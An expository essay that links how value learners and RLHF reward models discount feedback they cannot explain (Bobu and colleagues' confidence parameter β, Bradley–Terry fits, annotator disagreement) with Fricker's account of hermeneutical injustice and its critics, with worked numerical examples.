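# When value learners ignore people whose concerns fall outside their concepts

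## How machines learn what people value, and what they have no concept for

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback and acts on the result. Engineers build them because most goals are hard to write down in advance. The designer of a household robot doesn't know how each owner wants it to treat their belongings, and most people can pick the better of two chatbot answers without being able to define a good answer. So the system collects demonstrations, corrections, comparisons or ratings, and uses them to judge which of a set of candidate goals people have. That set may not include the goal a person actually has.

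Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a simple case. A robot arm is carrying a cup. The person beside it would like the cup nearer the table, so they push the arm down, and when it rises again they push again. The sensors register every push. But the designers gave the software no measure of distance to the table (beyond what it needs to avoid a collision), so "nearer the table" isn't among the goals it can consider. Two things can happen next:

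- The software credits the push to a wish it does represent. The push also changed the arm's speed, say, and its distance from a laptop. If the software has entries for those, the robot may start steering around laptops.
- The software treats the push as noise, and the arm goes back to its old path.

Neither response brings the cup closer to the table. Treating the push as noise does less damage, because the robot doesn't learn a preference that nobody has, but the person can keep pushing indefinitely without effect.

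### Features and the goals a learner can consider

A feature is a measurable aspect of an outcome that the learner can give weight to, such as distance from a table or politeness. In one of their set-ups Bobu and colleagues used three: how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how far it intrudes into a zone around a laptop. The usual way to turn features into a goal is a weighted sum:

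r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + w₃φ₃(x)

Here x is an outcome (for the arm, a whole path through the room), each φ is the value of one feature for that outcome, each w is the weight on that feature, and r is the total score. Bobu and colleagues write the sum as a cost, so lower is better, but only the sign differs. The designers fix the features, and the machine learns the weights.

The hypothesis space is the set of goals or preferences that a value learner can consider. With a weighted sum, it contains one goal for each combination of weights. To keep the computation manageable for demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues let each weight be 0, ½ or 1 and merged combinations that differed only in overall size, which left 19 possible goals. That is a very coarse grid, but a finer one would only add more combinations of speed, table and laptop, so it wouldn't help somebody who wants the cup kept away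 from their body.

Misspecification occurs when what a person wants matches nothing in the learner's hypothesis space, the list of goals it considers possible. It's easy to confuse with ordinary uncertainty. A careful learner may assign a probability to every goal on its list and revise them all as evidence comes in, but the probabilities must add up to one even if every goal on the list is wrong. As Bobu and colleagues point out, such methods try to identify the correct hypothesis without checking whether any hypothesis is correct.

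Misspecification also differs from a shortage of examples. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study robots that have the right feature but have seen too few demonstrations that bear on it, perhaps because people found that part of the task awkward to show. Their robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations, which is a sensible way to fix a shortage. This can't help when the robot lacks the feature, because the robot can't name what it needs to ask about.

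The gap is easy to see when features are hand-picked, but Bobu and colleagues stress that any model can fail to capture what moved a person. The models that score chatbot answers often use the same weighted sum, but their features come from a neural network, and nobody chose or named them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) list 4,096 features for the small LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. With so many, it's hard to say what is missing. Bobu and colleagues also concede that in a rich hypothesis space, there may always be some goal that fits what a person did, even when the person had something else in mind, so the learner is more likely to misread the person than to find that no goal fits.

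### How a choice becomes evidence

People slip, get tired and push the wrong way, so a value learner can't take each action as a perfect statement of a wish. Most of them use a noisy-choice model, which the literature usually calls Boltzmann rationality. Options that score better get chosen more often, and a number called β sets how much more often:

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β·r(c′)) over every available option c′)

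β is the confidence parameter: a number for how closely a person's choices follow the modelled preferences. At zero every option is equally likely, so the choices look random and teach the learner nothing. As β grows without limit, the model expects the person to pick the best option every time.

The formula covers more than explicit choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that it applies to demonstrations, comparisons, shoving a robot away and switching it off, once one specifies what else the person could have done. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) likewise models an emergency stop as a choice between the path that ends at the stop and the path the robot would otherwise have followed.

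With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of β times the score difference, and it turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point more than B and β is 1, the predicted probability that people choose A is about 73%. With the same score difference, it is 95% when β is 3 and 52%, barely above chance, when β is 0.1. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes that the model also captures people's tendency to make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal.

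To learn, the system runs the model backwards and shifts probability towards whichever goals made the observed choice likely. Both failures with the cup fall out of this arithmetic. Suppose the learner has two candidate goals, one about laptops and one about speed, and starts with even odds. The person pushes the arm towards the table. By accident, the new path scores 0.2 points better than the old one on the laptop goal and 0.2 worse on the speed goal. If the learner treats each push as a choice between the two paths, its probability for the laptop goal develops like this:

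| β | After one push | After ten pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 55% | 88% |
| 5 | 73% | over 99.9% |

The person never thought about the laptop, but at a high β their persistence makes the learner almost certain that they did. At a β near zero, their persistence has almost no effect. No value of β gives the learner a concept of the table. If the two paths matched on both features, the score difference would be zero whatever the weights, and the learner would stay at even odds however long the person persisted. This is a toy example, but Bobu and colleagues saw the same kind of misreading in practice. When people guided the arm away from their own bodies along paths that also avoided a laptop, the learner inferred that they were concerned about the laptop.

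A learner can sometimes detect unexplained feedback, which is feedback that looks unlikely under every hypothesis the learner has. Bobu and colleagues assume that people don't like to waste effort, so a hard push that gains nothing on any listed feature is unlikely whichever listed goal the person has. One response is to lower β for that piece of feedback, so that the learner learns less from it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, the 2018 first version of this robot work, proposed this, and the robot learned fewer false lessons in the experiments. Lowering β is one form of discounting, which means giving feedback less weight, or none, because the learner or data pipeline treats it as unreliable or unexplained.

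The value of β means nothing by itself, because choices reveal only the product of β and the scores, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out. If every score is doubled and β is halved, the model predicts the same choices. Bobu and colleagues therefore hold the overall size of the weights constant before they compare one β with another, and Liu and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry model without β.

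A low β can come from a careful person whose reason for acting isn't among the model's hypotheses, just as it can from someone acting erratically. Someone who steadily pushes the robot's arm towards the table may get the same β as someone who flails at it. The literature often calls β the "rationality" parameter, which obscures this by making a low value sound like a fact about the person. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a gap in the hypothesis space from a wrong model of how people choose.

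### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The value learners that most people have met are chatbots, and the main method for teaching them what people value is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a person says which is better. If several people judge the same answers, the developers may combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. They then use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores outputs, by fitting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model, and developers increasingly let another AI system make some of the comparisons.

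The comparisons come from annotators, people paid or asked to rate, label or compare items so that a model can learn from their judgments. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) collects what the big developers have said about them. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later chatbots, OpenAI used 40 contractors found through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. About half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models relied on crowdworkers in the United States, 68% of them white.

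Since then the companies have said much less. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it engages workers through "data work platforms" for "preference selection" and other tasks, but the section on these workers doesn't give their number, countries or backgrounds. Research datasets can come with more detail. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were paid $28 to $90 an hour and told to give their own opinions rather than follow a rubric.

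A standard reward model gives each answer one score and doesn't record who prefers it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors in measuring a shared truth. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, similarly note that developers typically set the rationality parameter β to one constant for all annotators and comparisons, as if everyone were equally reliable about everything.

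If 80 of 100 annotators prefer answer A and the other 20 prefer B for a shared reason, the Bradley–Terry model fits the same score difference as it would if all 100 preferred A but each clicked the wrong button one time in five. At a β of 1, that difference is about 1.39 points. The first case is systematic disagreement, which is stable and shared within a group, and the second is random error, but the fitted scores don't distinguish them. This differs slightly from the problem of the cup, because the 20 may have a concern that the reward model represents perfectly well and have simply been outvoted. Or their reason may correspond to no feature in the model, in which case even a developer who wanted to give them more weight would have trouble teaching the model what they meant.

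Whether the 20 made a mistake depends on what the developer hired them to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, those who supply independent evidence, and those who have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. If their job is to reproduce what OpenAI's researchers would have said, a different answer is an error, and a developer can reasonably discard it. But disagreement is part of the information the developer asked for when annotators are hired to report what a community finds offensive.

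### Who gets discounted, and whether that wrongs them

A learner has good reasons to discount feedback it can't explain. Some annotators click at random and some pushes are accidents, so treating all feedback as meaningful would make the learner worse for everyone. The worry is that discounting may harm some people more than others. The cup case doesn't show this, since an arm with no feature for the table ignores everyone who cares about the table. For the harm to be unequal, the concerns missing from the hypothesis space must be more common among some people than others. One obvious hypothesis, which still needs evidence, is that designers pick features and write instructions based on concerns they have heard of, so people with other concerns produce more feedback that the learner can't explain.

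So the first part of the question is factual: do discounting methods fall harder on some groups than on others?

If they do, the second question is whether that is a hermeneutical injustice, Miranda Fricker's term for the wrong done when unequal participation in making shared concepts leaves a group's experience hard to understand or convey. A learner with a missing feature clearly resembles this case, and Coyne remarks that groups may suffer some form of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers, when a pipeline excludes them from judgments about what is harmful. But showing that a method burdens a group would not settle the question, because the method could do so simply because the group is small, or because somebody understands its members well but distrusts them.

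## The philosophical account of hermeneutical injustice

"Hermeneutical" means "related to interpretation". Fricker set out an early version of the account in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006) and gave it its standard form a year later in her book *Epistemic Injustice*. Much of the debate since then has returned to one example, a woman's application for unemployment benefits.

### Carmita Wood

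In 1966 Carmita Wood took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University, and five years later a promotion brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) recounts how the professor brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and made suggestive gestures where she could see them. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors couldn't relieve. She applied for a transfer, didn't get one, and quit.

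When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official at the New York Department of Labor asked why she had left her job. She couldn't find a way to describe what the professor had done, so she said her reasons were "personal". The department turned her down, and her appeal failed. In 1975 she went for help to Lin Farley, a former colleague who belonged to a feminist consciousness-raising group, where women met to compare their experiences. Every woman there had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it. They needed a name for the behaviour to advertise the meeting, and somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

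Fricker argues that Wood came up against a gap in the "collective hermeneutical resource", which Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, describes as the pool of concepts that almost anyone can use and expect almost anyone else to understand. In 1974 the pool contained flirting and office humour but not sexual harassment, and Fricker doesn't think this was an accident. People try hardest to understand what it serves them to understand. Men dominated journalism, politics, law and the universities, where much of the making and spreading of concepts happens, and this concept wouldn't have served their interests. Fricker calls the women's position hermeneutical marginalisation, which means that a group has an unequal share in the practices by which a society forms its concepts.

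Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, uses an idea from the philosopher Rachel Fraser to explain why Wood couldn't just say that a professor kept touching her. A concept fits a speaker's purpose if the listener is likely to draw the conclusions the speaker needs from it, and unlikely to draw damaging ones. If Wood had said that the professor made her uncomfortable, the official probably wouldn't have concluded that she had suffered a serious wrong and deserved benefits. "He sexually harassed me" could well have led him to that conclusion. So a person can have plenty of words for the physical events and still lack a concept that fits their purpose.

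Philosophers disagree about whether Wood lacked understanding or only the official did. Fricker's 2007 book describes the experience as barely intelligible even to Wood. But Clanchy reports that Mason, Berenstain and Nathan find this hard to reconcile with her decision to seek out a feminist group. Berenstain's *White Feminist Gaslighting* (2020) argues more broadly that Fricker leaves out the earlier resistance of women of colour to harassment at work and so fails to treat them as knowers. Clanchy describes Wood as a Black single mother, yet Fricker attributes her difficulty to the marginalisation of women alone.

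Wood's going to Farley suggests that she suspected her trouble had something to do with being a woman, but not that she had a clear idea of what the wrong was. Fricker's 2016 account is closer to this middle position. It says that Wood found the professor's behaviour upsetting, demeaning and confusing, and was somehow aware that none of those words captured it. The historical record may not settle how much she understood. Hardly anyone disputes that the official failed to understand her, and Clanchy's argument relies only on that failure.

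### Four conditions

Writers have since applied Fricker's term very widely. Clanchy lists papers about trans people, asylum seekers and survivors of genocide, but also about stand-up comedians and non-human animals. Radi (2022), in *Injusticia hermenéutica*, complains of "hyperinflation" and asks what makes a case both unjust and hermeneutical. It helps to have the account as a checklist. Dougherty (2023), in *Toward an Agential Conception of Hermeneutical Injustice*, and Clanchy each divide it into four conditions, in slightly different ways, and together they come to roughly this:

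1. There is a gap in the concepts that a society holds in common.
2. Because of the gap, a person can't make a significant experience intelligible, either to themselves or to somebody they need to understand it.
3. The gap results from hermeneutical marginalisation, and the person belongs to the marginalised group.
4. The person is unfairly disadvantaged as a result.

Fricker distinguishes hermeneutical injustice from bad luck by whether the person has been marginalised. Her 2007 book gives the example of someone with an illness that medicine doesn't understand yet. That person may suffer as badly as Wood from being unable to explain what is happening to them, but Fricker calls it bad luck if nobody has unfairly kept them or people like them from helping to form concepts.

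On Fricker's account, a gap in shared concepts makes someone a victim of hermeneutical injustice only if it disadvantages them. Wood's professor also lacked the concept of sexual harassment, so he couldn't fully grasp what he was doing. Fricker accepts that this was bad for him, both morally and as a matter of knowledge, but she thinks a gap does no injustice to a group that gains a social advantage from it. Clanchy doubts this and is willing to count the professor as a victim, without excusing what he did. If being good is part of living well, as Aristotle thought, then a man whose society gives him no means of seeing his own wrongdoing has also lost something.

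Beverley, in *Speak No Evil*, reads Fricker as holding that marginalisation is a standing condition, while hermeneutical injustice happens only when somebody tries to make an experience intelligible and fails. Beverley imagines Sally, whose husband abuses her and who has learned to cope by never thinking about it. Because she doesn't try to understand what is happening, she suffers marginalisation but no hermeneutical injustice. On this reading, the injustice also excludes the extreme case that José Medina calls "hermeneutical death", in which people lose the capacity to take part in making and sharing meanings at all. The label can therefore fail to cover people who have given up on being understood. Beverley accepts this uncomfortable result, because otherwise little would distinguish the injustice from the marginalisation behind it.

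Hermeneutical injustice requires a conceptual gap, which rules out much ordinary group ignorance. Fricker discusses post-war British war films, which left out the Black Caribbean and African soldiers who had fought. White audiences forgot about these soldiers, though they had every concept they needed to remember them. They lacked knowledge, which a society can suppress without losing any concepts. Fricker says the same of most of what the philosopher Charles Mills called "white ignorance". Such ignorance is a wrong, and often a more blameworthy one than Wood's official committed, but it isn't hermeneutical injustice.

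### Joe and the police

Fricker calls a hermeneutical injustice systematic when the marginalisation behind it is part of a wider pattern of social powerlessness, as women's was. She calls other cases incidental, and takes an example from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*. Jed Parry, who has the delusion that the narrator, Joe, is in love with him, waits outside Joe's home, phones at all hours and wants to convert him to Christianity. When Joe rings the police, the officer works through a list of questions about whether Parry has harmed him, threatened him or his property, or tried to blackmail him, and Joe has to keep answering no. When Joe finally gets to explain that Parry wants to save him, the officer tells him that the country has religious freedom and ends the call, but Parry later tries to have Joe killed.

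Joe understands his situation well and could explain it to almost anyone except the people he most needs to convince. He is also white, educated, straight and middle-class, so Fricker treats his exclusion as a one-off, confined to this part of his life. But it's hard to see how he is excluded at all. Clanchy, following Komarine Romdenh-Romluc, points out that Joe is a journalist, and Fricker names journalism as one of the professions with the most power to shape concepts. The officer also dismisses him only towards the end of the call, after his attempt to explain has already failed, so the dismissal can't be the marginalisation that caused the failure.

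Clanchy keeps the requirement of marginalisation but drops the requirement that the victim belong to the marginalised group. Most stalking victims are women, but men mostly shaped the concept. Clanchy traces it from a 1976 newspaper story about a serial killer through a run of horror films, all directed by men, to California's 1990 law, which legislators rushed through after a fan murdered an actress. Someone whose idea of stalking came from these sources might well not apply it to a man who wasn't famous and whose pursuer hadn't threatened anyone. On Clanchy's view, an injustice to women also harmed Joe, because the police might have had a concept that fitted him too if women had had more say in shaping it.

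Clanchy presents this conjecture about a fictional policeman as no more than plausible. In a second example, which doesn't depend on the history of stalking, a man called Smith quits his job in the early 1970s because his boss sexually harasses him. A claims investigator fails to understand him for the same reason that the official failed to understand Wood. It would be odd to say that the same gap wronged Wood but merely inconvenienced Smith. Clanchy would therefore redraw Fricker's distinction so that a case is systematic if the victim belongs to the group whose marginalisation caused the gap, and incidental otherwise. One could still say that Smith and Joe suffered harm but no injustice. Either way, the explanation has to include the marginalisation of some group, because Clanchy agrees that without it there would only be harm.

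### When the listener understands but doesn't believe

Testimonial injustice means giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who they are. Fricker's example is a scene from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and his fiancée Marge rightly suspects Ripley, because Ripley has the rings that Dickie told her he would never take off. When she tells Dickie's father, he puts her suspicion down to female intuition. He understands the accusation and has all the concepts he needs to assess it, but he doesn't take it seriously because it comes from her.

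Giving a speaker too little credibility isn't always testimonial injustice, since the listener may have misjudged them in good faith. The encyclopedia describes Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who grows up believing that women are bad at abstract thought and never encounters evidence against it. Fricker thinks he is mistaken but not yet prejudiced. He becomes prejudiced if he goes to university, studies beside very able women and still doesn't change his mind.

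A rough way to tell the two injustices apart is to imagine a different speaker. If a man had told Greenleaf about the rings, Greenleaf would probably have listened. A different speaker wouldn't help in Smith's case, because the gap is in the concepts themselves. Testimonial injustice also has a culprit, the listener whose prejudice does the damage, whereas Fricker insists in her 2007 book that no agent perpetrates a hermeneutical injustice.

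In practice, testimonial and hermeneutical injustice make each other worse. Fricker argues that when listeners keep disbelieving members of a group, the group's ideas don't become part of the shared understanding, and the group becomes more marginalised. The resulting gaps in that understanding make its members sound confused when they try to explain themselves, which gives listeners another reason to doubt them.

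Fricker's book adds that a gap can concern style, or how people say things, as well as content, or what they can say. If a society hears an emotional or intuitive way of speaking as irrational, people who speak that way will struggle to get their point across even when every concept they need is available. In slides on what they call "form of expression bias", Fetterolf and Hall suggest that Greenleaf discounts what Marge knows because she presents it intuitively. If he would have believed her had she set out the evidence about the rings like a lawyer, the obstacle was her style; otherwise it was prejudice against her as a woman. The screenplay has no such scene, and his response would be hard to interpret anyway, because the stereotype that women are intuitive is a prejudice about both a style and a group.

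### Groups that already have the concepts

Wood's group had to invent a term, but many marginalised groups have for years had good words for their experiences that other people don't understand. Medina, Mason and Kristie Dotson objected that Fricker's account didn't cover such cases. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, traces the objection to two readings of "collective". Medina took the collective resource to be every group's concepts added together, while Mason and Dotson took it to be the only concepts there are. On either reading, once a group has its own concept, the collective resource has no gap, and so there is no hermeneutical injustice.

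Fricker replied that she had always meant the concepts that groups share, so a group can have an excellent concept that isn't shared. She gives the example of Black Caribbean immigrants to Britain after the Second World War. White Britons discussed whether to accept or reject them. The immigrants thought of themselves as British citizens, a status the Empire had already given their parents, so to them the question of acceptance didn't arise. They understood their own position but couldn't communicate it. Beverley doubts that all this was in the original theory, remarking that "theory extensions are cheap", but agrees that the clarification answers the objection.

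Goetze then describes the harm as an important experience lacking intelligibility at a crucial moment, whether the person can't understand it or understands it but can't convey it. Goetze distinguishes six kinds of case by who has the relevant concept at that moment. Several use the story of Wendy Sanford, a well-off Republican who blamed herself for her depression after her son's birth in the 1960s, until a friend took her to a feminist meeting where she learned about postnatal depression.

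| Goetze's name for it | Does the person have the concept? | Does their own group? | Does some other group? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effacement | No | No | No | Wood before the group coined the term |
| Isolation | Yes | No | No | The last survivor of a culture, whose neighbours can't grasp what hunting means to him |
| Separation | No | No | Yes | Sanford before the meeting |
| Ghettoization | Yes | Yes | No | Black immigrants who saw themselves as British citizens |
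| Exportation | Yes | No | Yes | Sanford trying to explain postnatal depression to her husband (imagined) |
| Obstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sanford as a feminist, facing people who resist the idea (imagined) |

The table assumes that everyone in a group has all of the group's concepts, which Goetze admits is a simplification. But it does show that different cases need different help. Nobody could have taught Wood the concept she needed, because nobody had it yet, whereas Sanford only needed someone to introduce her to people who did have the concept she lacked. The immigrants needed neither kind of help, because the people they were talking to were the ones missing a concept.

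### Refusing a concept, and having the wrong ones

When people have been offered a concept, failing to use it starts to look like a choice. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, summarises two accounts of this. Gaile Pohlhaus uses the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for the refusal of people in dominant positions to adopt concepts that marginalised groups have made. Dotson uses "contributory injustice" for the wrong people do when they rely on prejudiced concepts although they could have used better ones, and so stop members of the group from contributing to what the society knows. Suppose that, ten years later, an official had turned down a claim like Wood's after dismissing "sexual harassment" as feminist jargon. The claimant would have been no better off than Wood, but this time the official would have been at fault.

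Medina has argued that such people are perpetrators of hermeneutical injustice. Fricker agrees that a listener who resists a concept out of self-interest deserves blame, but says they perpetrate only their own part in a broader injustice. The disagreement affects what one should do, because spreading a concept is the remedy when no one outside the group has heard of it, but may achieve very little when people have heard of it and refuse it.

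Falbo's revision concerns cases where no concept is missing. A jury convicted Brock Turner, a student swimmer at Stanford, of sexually assaulting Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Everyone involved knew what a rapist was. Yet a friend of Turner's wrote to the judge that "rape on campuses isn't always because people are rapists", and that Turner was not a monster. Turner's father wrote at length about his son's sporting and academic achievements. The judge sentenced Turner to six months in jail, and he served three. Falbo argues that the ideas of the "golden boy" who could do no wrong and of the rapist as a creepy stranger had crowded out an accurate one. People can have a concept and still misapply it, as when someone who knows what fruit is doesn't count an avocado.

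Falbo calls this positive hermeneutical injustice, because it comes from the presence of bad concepts, and calls the familiar kind negative. Fricker's treatment of the forgotten soldiers suggests the reply that people who have a concept and don't apply it are failing at the level of belief, which is a different problem. Testimonial injustice also seems to cover much of what happened to Miller, since people understood her and didn't believe her. Falbo answers that they disbelieved her because of the distorting ideas, and that these persist because some groups have too little authority over how a society revises and applies its concepts. That is close enough to Fricker's explanation of Wood's case that the shared name seems fair. The name matters less than the practical point that filling a gap may not be enough, because people can keep applying the old concepts instead of the new one.

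Dougherty disputes the claim that no agent perpetrates hermeneutical injustice. Her example is Clare, whose wife Sarah threatens her and throws things at her. Clare has seen advertisements for domestic violence services and knows that the problem is real, but she blames the outbursts on herself or on trouble at Sarah's job. Common myths, such as the belief that abuse always involves physical injury or that only men commit it, make it harder for her to recognize the abuse. Sarah has also isolated Clare from people who might have told her what was happening, by insisting that they move across the country from Clare's family and friends and by getting angry when Clare tries to make new friends. Dougherty calls this an agential hermeneutical injustice, one that arises directly from somebody's intentional acts, even if that person doesn't know that they are causing an injustice of this kind.

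Dougherty concludes that victims don't have to be hermeneutically marginalised. It's enough that a prejudiced narrative or another person interferes with their use of a concept. In Fricker's account, marginalisation is what makes the harm an injustice, and Dougherty replaces it with prejudice or the abuser's intention. Sarah cuts her wife off from everyone who could have corrected her, so it seems strained to reply that Sarah is only exploiting existing myths and is therefore the perpetrator of just part of the injustice, as in Fricker's answer to Medina. The drawback of Dougherty's revision is that it makes the category much wider, including wrongs that have little to do with who gets to make a society's concepts.

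### Better listeners or better institutions

Fricker's best-known remedy is a virtue she calls hermeneutical justice. A listener with this virtue stays alert to the possibility that a speaker is struggling because the shared concepts are inadequate, not because the speaker is a fool or is talking nonsense. Goetze says that listeners should at least give the speaker the benefit of the doubt. If there is time, they can help the speaker try different wordings, or talk to others in the same situation who may already have the words. An official with this virtue might have noticed how much trouble Wood was having with a simple question and wondered what she was trying to describe with the word "personal".

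Goetze says that a listener with this virtue tries to understand an unfamiliar interpretation before criticising it, but may still criticise it. In *Hermeneutical Injustice and the Problem of Authority*, Romdenh-Romluc points out that Fricker writes as though the disadvantaged group lacks concepts, when often two groups have competing views of the world. Repairing the injustice then seems to involve deciding whose view is right. The women in Farley's group were right, but someone still had to judge that they were.

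Elizabeth Anderson has a different objection, which Goetze quotes. She compares individual virtue in the face of massive structural injustice to private charity in the face of mass poverty. It helps in particular cases, but redesigning the institutions would be better. Anderson proposes social integration: equal access to good education, and fair representation of all groups in politics, journalism and the universities, so that all of them help make the common concepts. The objection has force in Wood's case because a sympathetic official would still have worked under rules that required a recognised reason for quitting, and the next claimant might have met somebody less sympathetic. Fricker largely agrees. Her 2016 chapter asks for social policies and institutions that make participation more equal, as well as for better listeners, so the dispute is mostly about which deserves more attention.

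Clanchy suggests making people depend less on being understood, an option neither of them considers. Wood needed the official to understand her only because her income depended on it. With a generous universal basic income, she could have left her job without explaining why to anybody. This wouldn't have given anyone the concept of sexual harassment or stopped the professor, but it would have prevented the particular injustice that Fricker describes.

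Clanchy also warns against assuming that people always want others to understand them, since they can have good reasons to keep some experiences unintelligible to outsiders. Fricker allows for this too, citing an interview in which the writer Alice Walker recalls growing up under segregation in the American South. Walker's parents taught their children to see white people as stunted and discussed them as if they were the weather. Explaining this view to white people could have been pointless or dangerous, and Fricker thinks keeping it within the community may have been a source of strength.

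## Learners that ignore feedback they cannot explain

Most current Bayesian methods for learning goals from demonstrations still need somebody to set β by hand, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. With β fixed, a learner can respond to a surprising action only by revising its estimate of what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues had the learner estimate β as well, so that it can also conclude that no goal on its list explains what the person did.

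The idea came from research on predicting where people will walk, in which a robot lowers its confidence in its predictions when people move in ways its model did not predict. Roboticists still use it for that purpose. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, estimates β and a person's destination together. Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to people who are trying to teach the robot. Their 2018 version, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, covered only pushes on the robot's arm, and the 2020 paper added full demonstrations.

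### Estimating the goal and β together

Write θ for a goal, meaning one combination of weights on the features. An ordinary Bayesian learner keeps a probability for each θ, but this one keeps a probability for each pair of θ and β. The demonstration experiments used 19 goals and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, so the learner tracked 171 pairs. When somebody guides the arm along a path x, the learner updates every pair:

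new probability of (θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × old probability of (θ, β)

The sign ∝ means that the learner then rescales the results to add up to one. P(x | θ, β) is the noisy-choice formula with costs in place of scores, so paths with lower costs are more likely. Its denominator should include every path the person could have taken, which isn't feasible for an arm with seven joints. Bobu and colleagues instead used 1,500 sample paths, each the best path for a randomly chosen goal. They concede that they can't justify this sampling method theoretically, but say it works well in practice.

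A high β puts nearly all the probability on paths that are good by the standards of θ, so it predicts the person well if they take one of those paths and very badly if they don't. A β near zero gives all paths about the same probability, so its predictions are never very bad. If the right goal is on the list, that goal with a fairly high β will usually predict the person better than chance does. But if the person's path looks bad by the standards of every θ, the lowest values of β predict it best under all of them. The learner therefore flags the feedback when the most probable β is below some threshold under every goal. The threshold has no natural value, and Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with a few simulated demonstrations.

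In one simulation, the researchers computed the best possible path for keeping the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. Although this demonstration was flawless, the learner spread its belief almost evenly over the goals and favoured the lowest values of β. It assigned a moderately high β to a real person's slightly clumsy demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, which the robot did have a feature for.

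### An example with four options

Suppose a person picks one of four options, whose costs on features A and B are (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,0). The learner considers two goals: θ1, which counts only the cost on A, and θ2, which counts only the cost on B. It also considers β values of 0, 1 and 5, and starts with equal probability on all six pairs of goal and β.

If θ1 is right and β is 1, the formula gives each option that is free on A a probability of 37%, and each option that costs something on A a probability of 13%. At a β of 5 the figures are 49.7% and 0.3%, and at a β of 0 every option gets 25%. The figures for θ2 are the same with A and B swapped. After watching a single choice, the learner has these beliefs:

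| The person chooses | Probability of θ1 | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 50% | 64% | 35% | 1% |
| (0,1) | 74% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1,0) | 26% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (0,0) | 50% | 22% | 33% | 45% |

Now suppose the person doesn't care about A or B, and chooses for a reason the learner has no feature for.

If that reason leads them to (1,1), the choice is equally bad under both goals. The learner still gives each goal a 50% probability, and its estimate of β moves towards 0. Since 0 is the most probable β under either goal, the learner raises the flag. If the person makes the same choice ten times, the probability of each goal is still 50%, and the learner assigns a 99.8% probability to β being 0.

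If the person's reason leads them to choose (0,1) instead, the choice looks sensible under θ1. Adding up the likelihoods over the three values of β gives 0.25 + 0.37 + 0.50 = 1.11 for θ1 and 0.25 + 0.13 + 0.003 = 0.39 for θ2, so the learner assigns θ1 a probability of 1.11/1.50, or 74%. The learner doesn't flag a problem, because the most probable β is 5 if θ1 is right. Overall, the probabilities of the three β values haven't changed. The learner misreads the person instead of ignoring them, and the error grows as they repeat the choice. After five identical choices, the learner assigns 97% probability to the person caring about A.

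The option (0,0) incurs no penalty on either feature. When someone picks it for an unrelated reason, the learner gains no information about θ but becomes more confident that one of the two goals it considers explains their choice.

So whether a learner ignores people or misreads them depends on how badly their choice happens to score on features they may not care about. Only one option in four triggers the warning here, but that proportion doesn't generalize, since a robot arm can move in many ways that look bad under every goal. The example does show that the test detects choices that look pointless, so it can miss choices made for reasons the learner lacks.

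### Stopping, discarding or weighting the plan

Bobu and colleagues describe three things a robot could do with the estimate of β:

- If the person and the robot are working on something together, such as carrying an object, the robot can stop and ask what the person meant when the flag goes up.
- If the robot is doing a task near someone who corrects it now and then, it can discard a correction that it can't explain and carry on.
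- If the robot plans under uncertainty, it can multiply the cost of each goal by β, so that the plan gives priority to the parts of the task it is surest about.

A planner can also average over β, which makes discarding input the extreme case of giving it less weight. If all the probability is at β = 0, the input leaves the robot's belief about goals unchanged, and the robot plans as if nobody had touched it.

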